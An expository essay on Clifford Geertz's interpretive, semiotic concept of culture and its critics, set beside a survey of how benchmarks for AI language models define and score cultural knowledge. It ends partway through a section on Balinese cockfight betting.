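# Geertz's interpretive concept of culture and its use in evaluating AI models

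## How anthropologists and benchmark builders each use the word culture

Clifford Geertz (1926–2006) was an American anthropologist who held that culture consists of systems of signs that people use and read in public. He saw the study of culture as interpreting what actions and objects mean to the people involved. Historians, geographers and political scientists took up ideas from his best-known book, the essay collection *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Since about 2023, computer scientists have also cited these ideas in work that tests whether AI models can serve people of many cultures. But most of their tests treat culture as something easier to count, such as dishes and festivals, facts about countries, or the answers that most people in a country give to a survey.

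### Culture in anthropology

Anthropologists learn about a people mainly through fieldwork, which means staying with them for months or years, joining in daily life and asking about what they see. Both this research and the written account of it are called ethnography. Geertz listed the routine tasks: winning people's trust, choosing informants, writing down texts, drawing up family trees, mapping fields and keeping a diary. He thought ethnography was defined by an effort of interpretation rather than by these techniques. He called this effort "thick description", a phrase he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of behaviour includes what the behaviour means to the people involved.

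Many definitions of culture go back to the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor. In *Primitive Culture* (1871), he called it "that complex whole which includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom" and every other capability or habit that people acquire as members of a society. This definition includes everything people learn from others but not what they inherit biologically. Tylor attributed the similarities among societies largely to the same causes working everywhere, and he regarded the differences as stages in a single development. On that assumption, a scholar can compare similar customs from distant societies and infer a general law.

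Franz Boas, who did much to shape American anthropology, objected to this procedure in an 1896 essay, *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology*. He accepted that human societies have many fundamental traits in common, but disputed what anthropologists inferred from this. If two peoples both wear masks at funerals, for example, they may have come to the practice by different routes, so the likeness is not evidence that they were at the same stage of development. For Boas, the aim of research was to explain why customs exist, which required tracing how each one developed in its own place. He still thought anthropologists might find general laws, and that comparing histories was a safer way to look for them than comparing end results. A University of Chicago lecture, *HSS 8 Franz Boas 1* (2020), describes how the concept of culture then changed from a ladder with European civilisation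 at the top to a set of customs and habits that one generation or group passes to another, and that environment and historical accident shape along the way.

Boas's argument changed how anthropologists explained customs but did not narrow the meaning of "culture". By 1973 Geertz thought that Tylor's definition obscured more than it revealed. His evidence was a chapter of about 27 pages in Clyde Kluckhohn's *Mirror for Man*, which he still considered one of the better introductions to anthropology. He counted eleven definitions of culture in the chapter, including the total way of life of a people, a way of thinking, feeling and believing, a storehouse of pooled learning, an abstraction from behaviour, and an anthropologist's theory about how a group in fact behaves. Kluckhohn then compared culture to a map, a sieve and a matrix.

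Definitions of culture differ on what there is to study. If culture is a people's total way of life, it includes their ploughs and kitchens, but if it is an abstraction from behaviour, it does not. If it is the anthropologist's theory, the people under study need not have it in mind. Geertz argued that one has to choose, and that a restricted concept with a definite argument behind it is better than a wide one without. He admitted that his own choice, the semiotic concept of culture (culture as interlocking systems of signs), was somewhat constricted and not entirely standard.

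After a philosophy degree at Antioch College, Geertz went to Harvard, where he worked with Kluckhohn and the sociologist Talcott Parsons supervised his doctorate. In 1952 he and his wife, the anthropologist Hildred Geertz, began two and a half years of fieldwork in a small town in Java, where they lived with a railway labourer's family and he studied religious life. He later worked in Bali, the setting of his well-known essay on cockfighting, and from the mid-1960s in Morocco. He taught at the University of Chicago from 1960, then moved in 1970 to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he stayed until his death. He usually tied his theoretical claims to a case from one of the places he had studied. The opening essay of the 1973 book, for example, builds on a story that a Moroccan informant told him in 1968.

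### How a benchmark scores a model

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it answers questions by repeatedly making such predictions. Researchers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An item is usually a question paired with a gold answer, the answer that counts as correct. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) gives some typical examples. One question asks where in Singapore the Merlion, a famous statue, is located, and its gold answer is a fact. Another asks whether men on the whole make better business executives than women. This question comes from opinion research and has no correct answer, so a benchmark builder who uses it takes survey respondents' answers as the standard.

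Items with short, fixed answers are easy to mark. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 questions across 11 language groups, each with a single answer that anyone can verify. Free-text responses are harder to mark, and human marking is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the response, sometimes against a gold answer or a list of criteria. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, argue that such judges need checking against human assessments, because preferences shared between models may make their agreement look better than it is.

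The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, so 70 correct answers out of 100 give 0.70. When the task is to find things, researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's list that is correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the model listed). Suppose a text mentions eight festivals and a model lists five names, four of them correct. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/8, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.62.

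There are two ways to calculate a single F1 across several categories. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so large categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the categories' scores, so a small category counts as much as a large one. If a test has 90 photographs from Japan and 10 from Bhutan, a model that always answers "Japan" gets a micro-F1 of 0.90 but a macro-F1 of about 0.47. The difference matters a good deal for cultural tests because the groups with few items are often the ones the builders were worried about.

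Other statistics measure how much raters agree, whether the raters are people or LLM judges. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 greetings as polite or rude and agree on 80. If each calls 50 greetings polite, chance would produce 50 agreements, and kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. If each calls 90 polite, chance would produce 82 agreements, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero.

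Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that 4 against 5 on a five-point scale counts less than 1 against 5. If the raters disagree a quarter as much as chance would predict, alpha is 0.75. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. If an expert gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and an LLM judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, r is 1 even though each of the judge's scores is one point lower.

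All these figures measure agreement, either with a gold answer or between raters. A high kappa shows that the annotators read the question in the same way, but whether the question captured anything important about their culture is a separate matter that depends on the builder's idea of culture.

### What the benchmarks count as culture

For *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 to see what tests of language models took culture to be. They found that none explicitly defined culture, beyond broad formulas such as the way of life of a group. What counted as culture depended instead on the dataset, so if a dataset held questions about food, food stood in for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call such stand-ins proxies and sort them into demographic ones, which identify the people (by country, language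 or religion, for instance), and semantic ones, which identify the subject matter (food, kinship, etiquette). A test about the festivals of one country uses a proxy of each sort. Region was the demographic proxy in 37 of the papers, language in 35, and both in 17. They consider using proxies sensible, since a single definition that researchers could act on is hard to find, and mainly ask researchers to state which facet of culture their data cover.

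Later surveys found the same habit in a much larger field. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) covers 127 publications in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It does offer a working definition of culture, in terms of collective ideas, shared language and social practices. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025. They leave the definition of culture to earlier surveys, and observe that many studies represent culture through language, region, nationality or demographic group, although these proxies capture different aspects of it. They also found that dataset builders draw on cultural research less often than on other sources, and suggest that the builders may be giving up conceptual precision for scale.

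Benchmark builders have practical reasons for using proxies for culture. *MAKIEval* (2025), a test that relies on the open database Wikidata, concentrates on food, music and clothing because they allow a more structured evaluation across languages. *CuBEs* (2026) uses country as a proxy for culture but warns that this may flatten differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity within a country. These choices make scoring possible because anyone can look up which country a dish comes from. The risk is reporting a score on the proxy as a score on culture. Orlowski and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers 90% of cultural questions correctly but may still have little grasp of cultural depth.

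In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and concluded that most treat culture as either a body of facts or a set of attitudes that a survey can capture. Few cover how people produce meaning in a particular situation. The sample is hand-picked, so it is a poor guide to exact proportions, but Hershcovich and colleagues describe the field in similar terms. They add another common kind of test, in which the model has to recognise a meaning that the builders fixed in advance.

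Tylor's definition suits this way of working because it covers any dish, law or belief, so a dataset of any of these can pass as a dataset of culture. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, note that the literature contains hundreds of definitions, then use Tylor's to explain what it would mean for a model to align with a culture. They took 30 questions and 303 Egyptian respondents from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll. They matched each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had four models answer in the role of each person. Averaged over the models, the answers matched the real person's in 27% of cases for Egyptians and 34% for Americans, excluding questions on which the matched pair had given the same answer. This is useful for comparing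 whose opinions the models predict better, but it does not show why a respondent in Cairo gave an answer or what the question meant to that person.

In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) say they sidestep the dispute over how to define culture. They treat it as the sum of its building blocks, from cuisines and hairstyles to moral values and deities. Shared meanings are one of these building blocks. For Geertz, they could not be one item on such a list, because a cuisine or a hairstyle belongs to culture only through what it signifies to somebody.

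*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites Geertz's 1973 book for the term "culture symbol", which it explains as an object, word or action that members of a culture identify as representative of it. This is narrower than Geertz's usage, in which a wink is a symbol although nobody regards it as an emblem of anything. The paper then extends the term to every concept that a language model associates with a culture. Li, Jiang and colleagues had three models complete sentences about a neighbour of a given nationality, such as what the neighbour probably likes to eat for dinner. They collected 100 completions for each of 8 topics and 110 countries and regions, extracted the foods, garments and musicians that the models named, and counted how many different ones the models named for each place.

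The counts differ widely between regions, and Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the models contain much more knowledge of some cultures than of others. Their starting definition let the members of a culture decide what was a symbol, but their procedure gives those members no part. When a model completes the sentence about an Algerian neighbour with couscous, the count for Algeria can go up by one. The score does not measure what, if anything, serving couscous conveys to the guests at an Algerian table.

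## Geertz's definition of culture as public meaning

Geertz based his definition of culture on conventions that people share and that a patient outsider can learn. In his view, the meaning of serving couscous to guests depends on such conventions among the people at the table. In "Religion as a Cultural System", an essay reprinted in the 1973 book, he called culture "an historically transmitted pattern of meanings embodied in symbols", which people use to communicate, preserve and develop their knowledge about life and their attitudes towards it. "Thick Description", which he wrote later as the book's opening chapter, describes the semiotic concept more briefly as "interworked systems of construable signs", meaning signs that somebody can interpret.

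Geertz says in the preface that his interests had shifted between the essays. Functionalism (explaining customs by what they do for a society) had become less prominent in his thinking, and semiotics (the study of signs) more so. But in both formulas, meaning belongs to signs that people use among themselves, and this was the central point of his disagreement with other anthropologists.

### Symbols as models

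Geertz reviewed several ways that writers on culture had used the word "symbol" before he chose one. Some used it for anything that signifies something else, so dark clouds were a symbol of rain. Others limited it to explicit conventions, such as a red flag for danger, and still others to figurative expressions, which left symbols in poetry but none in science. Geertz adopted the American philosopher Susanne Langer's definition, in which a symbol is any object, act, event, quality or relation that serves as a vehicle for a conception, and the conception is the symbol's meaning. The number 6 is a symbol, whether somebody writes it, imagines it or lays it out as a row of stones. So are the Christian cross, Picasso's painting *Guernica*, the word "reality" and the ending "-ing".

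On this definition, arithmetic and grammar belong to culture as much as ritual does. People also make and use symbols where others can watch, and Geertz wrote that cultural acts are "as public as marriage and as observable as agriculture". He still distinguished symbols from other things. Drawing a plan of a house is different from building the house, and houses are not in themselves symbols, though they often serve as symbols.

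Systems of symbols also give people information that they lack at birth. A beaver needs only a suitable site and materials to build a dam, because its physiology determines how it builds. Human genes contain no instructions for building dams. A human builder has to get the idea of a dam from a textbook, a blueprint or someone who already knows, or work it out with diagrams and words. Geertz called such sources "extrinsic" because they lie outside the body, in a world of common understandings that people are born into and that outlasts them. He thought people depended on these sources so completely that a person without symbols would be a "formless monster" with no sense of direction or self-control, rather than just an intelligent ape that lacked education.

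Geertz distinguished a *model of* something from a *model for* it. If an engineer charts how water flows through an existing dam, the chart is a *model of* that dam, because the engineer makes the chart match the dam. If builders then use the chart to put up another dam, it is a *model for* the new one, because they make the dam match the chart. Genes are only *models for*, since they guide an organism's growth but do not represent it to anybody. Geertz put the dance by which one bee directs another to nectar in the same class. *Models of* are much rarer, and he suspected that among animals only humans have them. He thought human thought was distinctive in its ability to switch between the two, treating a set of instructions as a picture and a picture as a set of instructions.

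Geertz applied the distinction to religion. A Javanese mystic stares into the flame of a lamp and sees what he takes to be a glimpse of the divine. The practice gives him a picture of what the world is like, and it also trains him in the strict control of feeling that his quiet way of life requires. His idea of God can be treated as a picture of reality or as a template for producing it, depending on which aspect one wants to study.

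The comparison with genes holds only up to a point, because a cell uses DNA without anybody understanding it, while a blueprint has no effect until someone reads and understands it. Geertz's definition allows for this reader, since a symbol can carry a conception only for somebody, but he said little about what happens in the reader's mind, and his critics pressed him on this.

### The argument that meaning is public

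"Culture is public because meaning is", Geertz wrote. He assembled the argument behind the sentence largely from other people's work.

Geertz took from the German sociologist Max Weber the idea that human beings live in "webs of significance" that they have spun themselves, and he identified culture with those webs. Culture is therefore something people make, and studying it means looking for meanings rather than the laws sought in experimental science. By Langer's definition of a symbol, meanings also have vehicles that other people can encounter.

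Geertz drew on two points from Gilbert Ryle. The first is that an act can have a definite meaning only where there is a public code for it, as when a movement of the eyelid counts as a wink. The second, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is that words for mental traits describe tendencies. To call a man a cigarette-smoker is to say that he tends to smoke, whether or not he is smoking now. Ryle likewise treated vanity as a tendency to boast, to seek out eminent people and to feel a pang when one of them forgets one's name. Geertz extended this to piety, which he treated as a readiness to perform certain acts and have certain feelings. He valued the analysis because it treated mental traits as observable, like the brittleness of glass, rather than as private sensations. It succeeds only partly, since some of the tendencies Ryle lists are tendencies to feel and daydream.

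Geertz's definition depends most on a premise from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that meaning is not private. Geertz did not argue for it. He remarked that the attack on "privacy theories of meaning" had been so familiar since early Edmund Husserl and late Wittgenstein that he need not repeat it. Wittgenstein's argument, in outline, starts with a man who writes a sign in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. If nothing outside him bears on whether he has used the sign correctly, then whatever seems right to him will be right, and there is no difference between following a rule for the sign and only thinking that he follows it. A sign needs that difference to have a meaning, and a shared practice supplies it. For example, a speaker who uses "she is singing" to mean that she sang last year has made a mistake, however sincere he is, because other speakers of English use the form differently.

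Geertz argued that most human behaviour signifies something, though there are exceptions such as involuntary twitches. Its meaning depends on socially established conventions, which no individual can set alone. Culture consists of these structures of meaning, so it is public. He went further and denied that culture is a psychological phenomenon, any more than genetics, the classification of wines or the Common Law is.

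Geertz's definition affects what an ethnographer looks for. He quoted a passage in which Wittgenstein describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions, where a visitor may master the language and still not understand the people. In Geertz's terms, the visitor lacks familiarity with the "imaginative universe" in which their acts are signs, rather than access to what they say to themselves. Susen (2024), in *The Interpretation of Cultures: Geertz Is Still in Town*, makes the same distinction, reading Geertz as less interested in what a particular winker hopes to achieve than in the code that allows anyone to wink.

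An earlier chapter of the 1973 book contains a bolder version of the claim. Geertz inferred that the human nervous system relies on public symbols to work, since the large human brain and human culture developed together. He concluded that thinking is mainly a public activity that takes place at the chessboard, on the football field or on the judge's bench, and only secondarily a private one. The claim that brains need public symbols to think fits poorly with his denial that culture is a psychological matter, because how brains take in those symbols then looks like part of the study of culture.

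### Three views that Geertz rejected

Some anthropologists had treated culture as a "superorganic" reality that exists above individuals and has its own forces and purposes. Geertz called this reifying culture. He saw culture as a context in which one can describe events intelligibly, not a power that causes them. If it were such a power, one could explain a sheep raid in Morocco by saying that Moroccan culture caused it. An observer who knows the context can recognize the raid as a challenge, but the context doesn't explain why these men issued it that day.

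Others defined culture as the observable pattern of behaviour in a community. Geertz objected that this reduces culture to bare events and so loses the difference between acts that look alike but mean different things.

Geertz criticized most a third view, which arose in reaction to the other two and was very widely held when he wrote. Its proponents called it ethnoscience, componential analysis or cognitive anthropology, and took their models from linguistics. Ward Goodenough, perhaps their leading figure, located culture in people's minds and hearts. Geertz quotes his definition, in which a society's culture is everything a person must know or believe to behave in ways that the other members accept.

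The definition has merits. It separates what people know from what they happen to do, and it provides a test, because members can tell whether a newcomer's conduct is acceptable. It also gives the anthropologist a task, which is to write down the knowledge that allows someone to behave acceptably as a system of rules. In English kinship, for example, an uncle is a male relative one generation above the speaker and not in the direct line of descent. Changing "male" to "female" gives the rule for an aunt. A full set of such rules would enable a stranger to use kinship words as English speakers do. Geertz called the general ambition an "ethnographic algorithm", a set of instructions that would allow anyone who followed them to pass for a native, physical appearance aside.

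### The quartet, the violin and the trade pact

Geertz admitted that Goodenough's position could look much like his own. Both men were interested in meanings and thought that a record of movements was not enough. To distinguish the two positions, Geertz used the example of a Beethoven quartet. He argued that the quartet is music, a structure of sounds that unfolds in time, and so not anybody's knowledge or belief about anything. He did not identify it with the score, the skills and knowledge that players need, the understanding that players and listeners have of it, or any single performance. He also denied that it is some mysterious thing beyond the material world. He expected most people to agree on reflection, though he allowed that a few would not.

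The second case is playing the violin, which requires habits, skill, knowledge, talent, the mood to play and a violin. Playing is none of these things. The third case is the Moroccan *mezrag*, a trade pact under which a robbed trader could ask a local sheikh for help in collecting damages. To make a pact, a person had to cut the throat of a lamb while chanting Quranic Arabic in front of the assembled men of the tribe, and had to want goods from far away. But the pact is neither the cutting nor the wanting. As evidence that it was nonetheless real, Geertz noted that the sheikh had executed seven of his own kinsmen after somebody stole a single worthless sheepskin from a trader called Cohen.

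All three examples show the same mistake of confusing an activity with something it requires. Nobody can wink without knowing what counts as winking, but knowing how to wink is not winking. Geertz is right about winks, quartets and pacts, but this damages Goodenough's position less than Geertz supposed, because Goodenough was defining culture, not winking. He could agree that a wink is more than knowledge, and still say that culture is the knowledge and winks are what people do with it. The examples show that knowledge and performance differ, but do not settle which of them should be called "culture".

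The quartet also suits Geertz's argument because a composer wrote it down, and most people accept that it exists while nobody is playing it. A pact like the mezrag depends much more on what people think. The French, who were then taking control of the region, had officially abolished the mezrag, but Geertz's informant told him that it continued. Geertz could take this as evidence that the pact lay in what people publicly did, whatever the law said. But a cognitive anthropologist could reply that it survived because enough people in the highlands still believed in it.

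Geertz said that we should ask about the import of a wink or a sheep raid, not its ontological status (what kind of thing it is). He wrote that it has the same status as rocks and dreams, since all of them are things of this world. *Who Owns Culture* (2013) points out a wider difficulty, which is that he nevertheless makes several claims about what kind of thing culture is. He says that it consists of ideas, does not exist in anyone's head, has the same status as a quartet, and is public. *Who Owns Culture* argues that anyone who treats culture as a subject in its own right has to explain how it relates to the things that make it up, and that an anthropologist with scientific ambitions cannot put this off forever. This objection is fair, because we know where to look for culture if it is public, but that doesn't explain what keeps it in existence when nobody is performing acts such as winking.

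### Why an algorithm would not be enough

Geertz also had reasons to distrust the ethnographic algorithm that do not depend on the quartet. One is that different rules can produce the same behaviour. Leaving aside uncles by marriage, "a brother of a parent" and "a son of a grandparent, other than one's father" pick out the same men, so a record of who calls whom "uncle" could not show which rule English speakers have in mind. This was a problem for the school because it placed culture in the mind. Geertz noted that its members had fallen into endless debate about whether their tables and tree diagrams reflected what people really thought or merely simulated it.

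Geertz also rejected passing for a native as the purpose of anthropology, writing that only "romantics or spies" would see any point in it. The anthropologist wants to converse with people, in a broad sense of the word, and this takes more than avoiding mistakes. A guest at a Moroccan dinner might follow perfect instructions and offend nobody, yet have no idea what the host meant by the choice of dish. Geertz did not believe that structural linguistics, computer engineering or any other advanced technique would allow scholars to "understand men without knowing them". He gave no proof of this, and it reads as a conviction from fieldwork. He did show that acceptable behaviour is weak evidence of understanding, because a person can produce it without knowing what it means.

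### Symbols cut off from action

Geertz believed that studying culture as a self-contained system of symbols was increasingly cutting scholars off from what they were supposed to study, which he called "the informal logic of actual life". In this approach, a scholar isolates the symbols, works out how they relate to one another, and then describes the whole system by its core symbols or underlying structure. Geertz still thought this was better than treating culture as learned behaviour or as mental phenomena, and he credited it with some of the most powerful ideas in the anthropology of his day.

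His reason, again from Wittgenstein, is that a symbol gets its meaning from the role it plays in people's lives, and not from its relations to other symbols alone. So a scholar has to find the meaning by examining events, not by arranging abstract elements into a neat pattern. Geertz accepted that a cultural system must have some coherence, or nobody would call it a system. But he warned against treating coherence as the main sign that a description is right, since nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story".

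The Moroccan informant told Geertz the story of Cohen, which shows what such an analysis would miss. In 1912 men from a tribe in revolt against the French robbed Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen invoked the trade pact and claimed damages of four or five times the value of his goods. His sheikh and a party of armed men seized the robbers' flocks. The robbers' tribe came out ready to fight, saw who had taken the sheep, and agreed after long talks to give Cohen five hundred sheep in damages. When he brought them home, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

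Someone who knew all the rules of the pact could explain why the seizure was a claim and not a plain theft, but could not have deduced what happened. As Geertz pointed out, Cohen might have decided not to press a claim that the French regarded as illegitimate, the sheikh might have refused to help him, and the robbers' tribe might have treated the raid as a real one and fought. The rules made each of these choices intelligible, but, as Geertz wrote, "Code does not determine conduct". The same objection applies to the algorithm, since it too would contain the code and leave out what people did with it.

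Geertz also saw a political danger here. An analyst absorbed in the pattern of symbols could lose touch with the economic and political facts that confine people everywhere, a failure he called "sociological aestheticism". To avoid this, he chose subjects such as violence, nationalism and status, where those facts are hard to ignore.

### The cognitive anthropologists' reply

Cognitive anthropologists answered that if a sign means something to people, they must have learned its meaning and must remember it from one occasion to the next. Strauss and Quinn (1997), in *A Cognitive Theory of Cultural Meaning*, begin from the way people internalise their experience, and illustrate their theory with research on how Americans understand marriage and success. They draw on connectionist models, or neural networks, in which many simple units are linked and experience strengthens some links and weakens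 others. Such a network can learn to respond to a situation without storing a rule for it. In the same way, a child who has seen many weddings could come to expect certain feelings and behaviour at the next one without ever being told what to expect.

Geertz attacked a theory that located culture in the mind and described it as formal rules. A connectionist can locate culture in the mind without such rules, and so avoids that part of his criticism. Strauss and Quinn also hold that cultural meanings are neither fixed nor constantly revised. This fits connectionist learning, in which habits built up over years change slowly.

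The French anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to Geertz's idea of meaning in *On Anthropological Knowledge* (1985). He argued that in a loose sense everything has meaning, since dark clouds mean rain, so meaning does not distinguish culture from anything else. In a stricter sense, such as the one linguists use, meaning is found throughout culture but is mixed with other things, including ecological and psychological facts, so culture cannot consist of meanings alone. The clouds are a weak example to use against Geertz, who had considered that sense of meaning and adopted another. The second argument is stronger, though Geertz had conceded part of it when he described the symbolic side of an event as something the analyst abstracts from the whole.

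Sperber (1986), in *Issues in the Ontology of Culture*, also gives an account of how culture exists, using marriage as his example. He imagines a people, the Ebelo, who have a relationship called *kwiss*, which an anthropologist translates as "marriage". When she reports that Peter and Mary are married, she is reporting that certain people hold them to be kwissed, without committing herself to the existence of the ancestral spirits who, the Ebelo believe, have blessed the couple. For Sperber, the marriage consists only of the right people having the right mental representation, and a wedding is a physical interaction that spreads this representation to them.

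Sperber compared the study of culture to epidemiology. An epidemiologist studies how a disease spreads through a population, and needs facts about water supplies and crowding that a doctor treating one patient may not need, but the disease is still biological. Sperber proposed that an anthropologist could similarly study how ideas spread without claiming that culture is a separate level of reality or reducing anthropology to individual psychology.

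*Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996), a later summary of this programme, describes chains in which mental representations and public productions alternate. For example, a woman who knows a story tells it, and a listener remembers it and retells it. Sperber argues that people usually alter what they pass on, but that a story or a ritual can stay recognisable for generations because the changes tend to pull versions towards certain forms. He attributes this partly to how human minds work and partly to local circumstances. Geertz's definition includes the words "historically transmitted", but he did not look for a mechanism of transmission and his argument does not provide one. He granted in passing that it would help greatly to know more about how cognition works.

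The reply defeats Geertz's claim that culture is not a psychological phenomenon. If everyone in the Moroccan highlands had forgotten the mezrag overnight, Cohen would have had no claim on anybody the next morning, even though the lamb's bones were still in the ground. Geertz's argument supports the true claim that culture does not exist in one person's head, but he wrote as though it supported something closer to the false claim that culture could exist without being in anyone's head.

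However, Geertz's central premise that no individual decides what an act means still holds, and Sperber's own example depends on it. A man who privately believes he is married to his neighbour is not married to her, because whether they are married depends on something outside his own mind. On Sperber's account, the Ebelo notion of kwiss determines whose belief counts. It may be enough that the priest and the couple believe the marriage took place, or the notion may require something else.

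Geertz was also right that an investigator has to begin with public meaning. Sperber's anthropologist cannot look inside anyone's mind, so she asks the Ebelo to describe their relationships in their own terms, and then decides which of their notions "marriage" best translates. Only then can she start to count how many of them believe that Peter and Mary are kwissed.

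## Thin and thick description, and how an interpretation is judged

An investigator who begins with public meaning needs a way to describe what people do that includes what it means to them. Geertz took his method from two late essays by Gilbert Ryle, who was working on a different problem. *Ryle remembered*, in the London Review of Books, explains that Ryle felt *The Concept of Mind* had left him without an account of silent reflection, which is what Rodin's *Thinker* is doing. Anyone can see that the thinker is sitting still, but that is a poor description of what he is doing. Ryle used a simpler case to explain what a better description would contain.

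### Five ways to contract an eyelid

Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is giving a friend a conspiratorial signal. A camera would record the same movement for both. Geertz lists five features of the second boy's act: he acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, has a particular message to convey, follows a socially established code, and keeps the others present from noticing. Where the code exists, contracting one's eyelids on purpose is winking, so the second boy's contraction and his wink are a single action.

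A third boy thinks the wink was clumsy and parodies it to amuse his friends. He also follows a code, that of clowning, so he exaggerates the movement and perhaps adds a grimace. His message is ridicule, and the joke fails if his friends think he is really winking or has a twitch. If he doubts his talent as a mimic, he may practise at home in front of a mirror, which makes the movement a rehearsal. Finally, the boy who winked may have had no secret to share, and may have faked the wink to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy.

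If the wink was a fake, the descriptions of the other acts change as well. The parodist is now mocking a pretence, and at the mirror he is practising a parody of a friend who faked a wink to deceive an onlooker. Ryle called this kind of account a thick description, and "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin one. An observer who mistakes the fake for a real wink will also misdescribe the parody, however closely he watches the parodist. A thin description can be very detailed, as a slow-motion film with measurements of every muscle would be. Some rubrics for scoring language models now borrow Ryle's distinction.

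Geertz added that even the twitch belongs to a cultural category. People who know about winking see a twitch as something other than a wink, so they do not respond to it. He concluded that an ethnographer never reaches facts that nobody has yet interpreted.

### Three readings of one flock

Ryle's boys share a code, unlike the three groups in Geertz's fieldwork story about the trader Cohen and his five hundred sheep. Cohen saw the sheep as damages the robbers owed him under the trade pact. The Berbers on both sides saw the seizure of the robbers' flock as a challenge from one tribe to another, which a payment could settle. The French officers had banned the pact, and to them a man returning from rebel territory with a flock of sheep looked like a spy.

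Cohen had told the captain of the local French fort what he meant to do, and the captain had unofficially let him go, at his own risk. Even so, when Cohen came back and explained where the sheep came from, the French could not believe him. Geertz called the affair a "confusion of tongues". He thought an analysis should first separate the Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation, and then show how their meeting at that time and place turned a traditional procedure into a farce. He admitted that he had brought this idea to the story rather than derived it from the story.

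Geertz heard the story fifty-six years after the events, so his notebook contained an informant's understanding of how Cohen, the sheikh and the French had understood one another. Geertz then interpreted that account in his essay. He used the term "first-order interpretation" only for a member's reading of their own culture. An anthropologist's reading is second or third order, and a study based on other anthropologists' books may be fourth order. Members also make second-order interpretations when they theorise about their own society, as informants often do. Geertz called ethnographies fictions in the old sense of "something made", but he did not mean that they were false.

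Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, argues that Geertz changed the meaning of Ryle's term when he moved from the example of winks to the example of sheep. For Ryle, a thick description is like a verb with adverbs. An officer cannot order a soldier just to obey. He has to name an action, such as lowering his arms, and the soldier obeys by doing it, so "he obeyed" depends on the thinner description "he lowered his arms". The sequence of the layers also matters, because hurrying to carry out an order to dig is different from carrying out an order to dig quickly. The observer does not have to add a personal view to give a thick description, since "The child eats his soup reluctantly" is as much a description as "The child eats his soup".

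Geertz held that ethnography consists only of thick description, and Descombes replies that the word "thick" then has nothing to contrast with. The readings in Cohen's story also do not build on one another as Ryle's layers do, because the claim for damages and the suspicion of spying are rival accounts of one event. Descombes concludes that what Geertz called description was hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. He also points out that people must already have languages in order to confuse them. Cohen and the captain misunderstood each other, but each could normally make himself understood among his own people.

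Descombes concedes to Geertz that most descriptions do not start from physical movements. Ryle's example suggests that they all do, because he chose an act so small that its thin description is a mere bodily movement. "He travelled from Paris to Lyon" is also a thin description, but it already reports something a person meant to do.

Geertz can also use this concession to resolve the difficulty. Everyone in the story could agree that Cohen came back with a flock he had not owned before. That description is thin in Descombes's sense, and without something like it nobody could say that the three groups were interpreting the same event. Geertz overstated his case when he wrote as though ethnographers had only interpretations of interpretations, since his own study of Balinese cockfighting depends on plain records of who bet what.

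### How the Balinese bet on cocks

*Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005), an essay first published in 1972, describes cockfighting in Tihingan, a Balinese village of about five hundred people. Clifford and Hildred Geertz arrived there in April 1958, and for ten days almost everyone behaved as if they did not exist. Then armed police raided an illegal cockfight. The couple ran with the crowd and followed a man into his yard, where he told a policeman that they had all spent the afternoon drinking tea and discussing culture. The next day the whole village teased them about it, and from then on people talked to them. Clifford Geertz later watched dozens of fights and obtained reliable figures on the main bet for 57 matches.

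In each match two cocks fight with steel spurs four or five inches long tied to their legs. An umpire times the intervals with a pierced coconut, which takes about 21 seconds to sink in a pail of water. The bird that dies first loses, even if the other dies a moment later.

A cockfight has two kinds of bet. The centre bet is between the owners of the two cocks, each with money from several allies, and it is always at even money. Spectators around the ring make side bets with one another, never at even money but at odds from 10 to 9 up to 2 to 1. A man backing the underdog shouts a number for the odds he wants, so "five" means 5 to 4. A man who prefers the favourite shouts its colour. They keep shouting until they find partners, and the losers pay in cash before the next match. Geertz wanted to know why the centre bet is at even money when the side bets on the same fight are not.

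His explanation starts with the size of the centre bet, which ranged from 15 to 500 ringgits and averaged 85, at a time when a labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day. An owner might accept even money on a slightly weaker bird for 15 ringgits, but he would hardly do so for 500. So when the stakes are high, both sides take great care to match the birds exactly. If one still seems stronger, they agree to tie its spur at a slightly worse angle.

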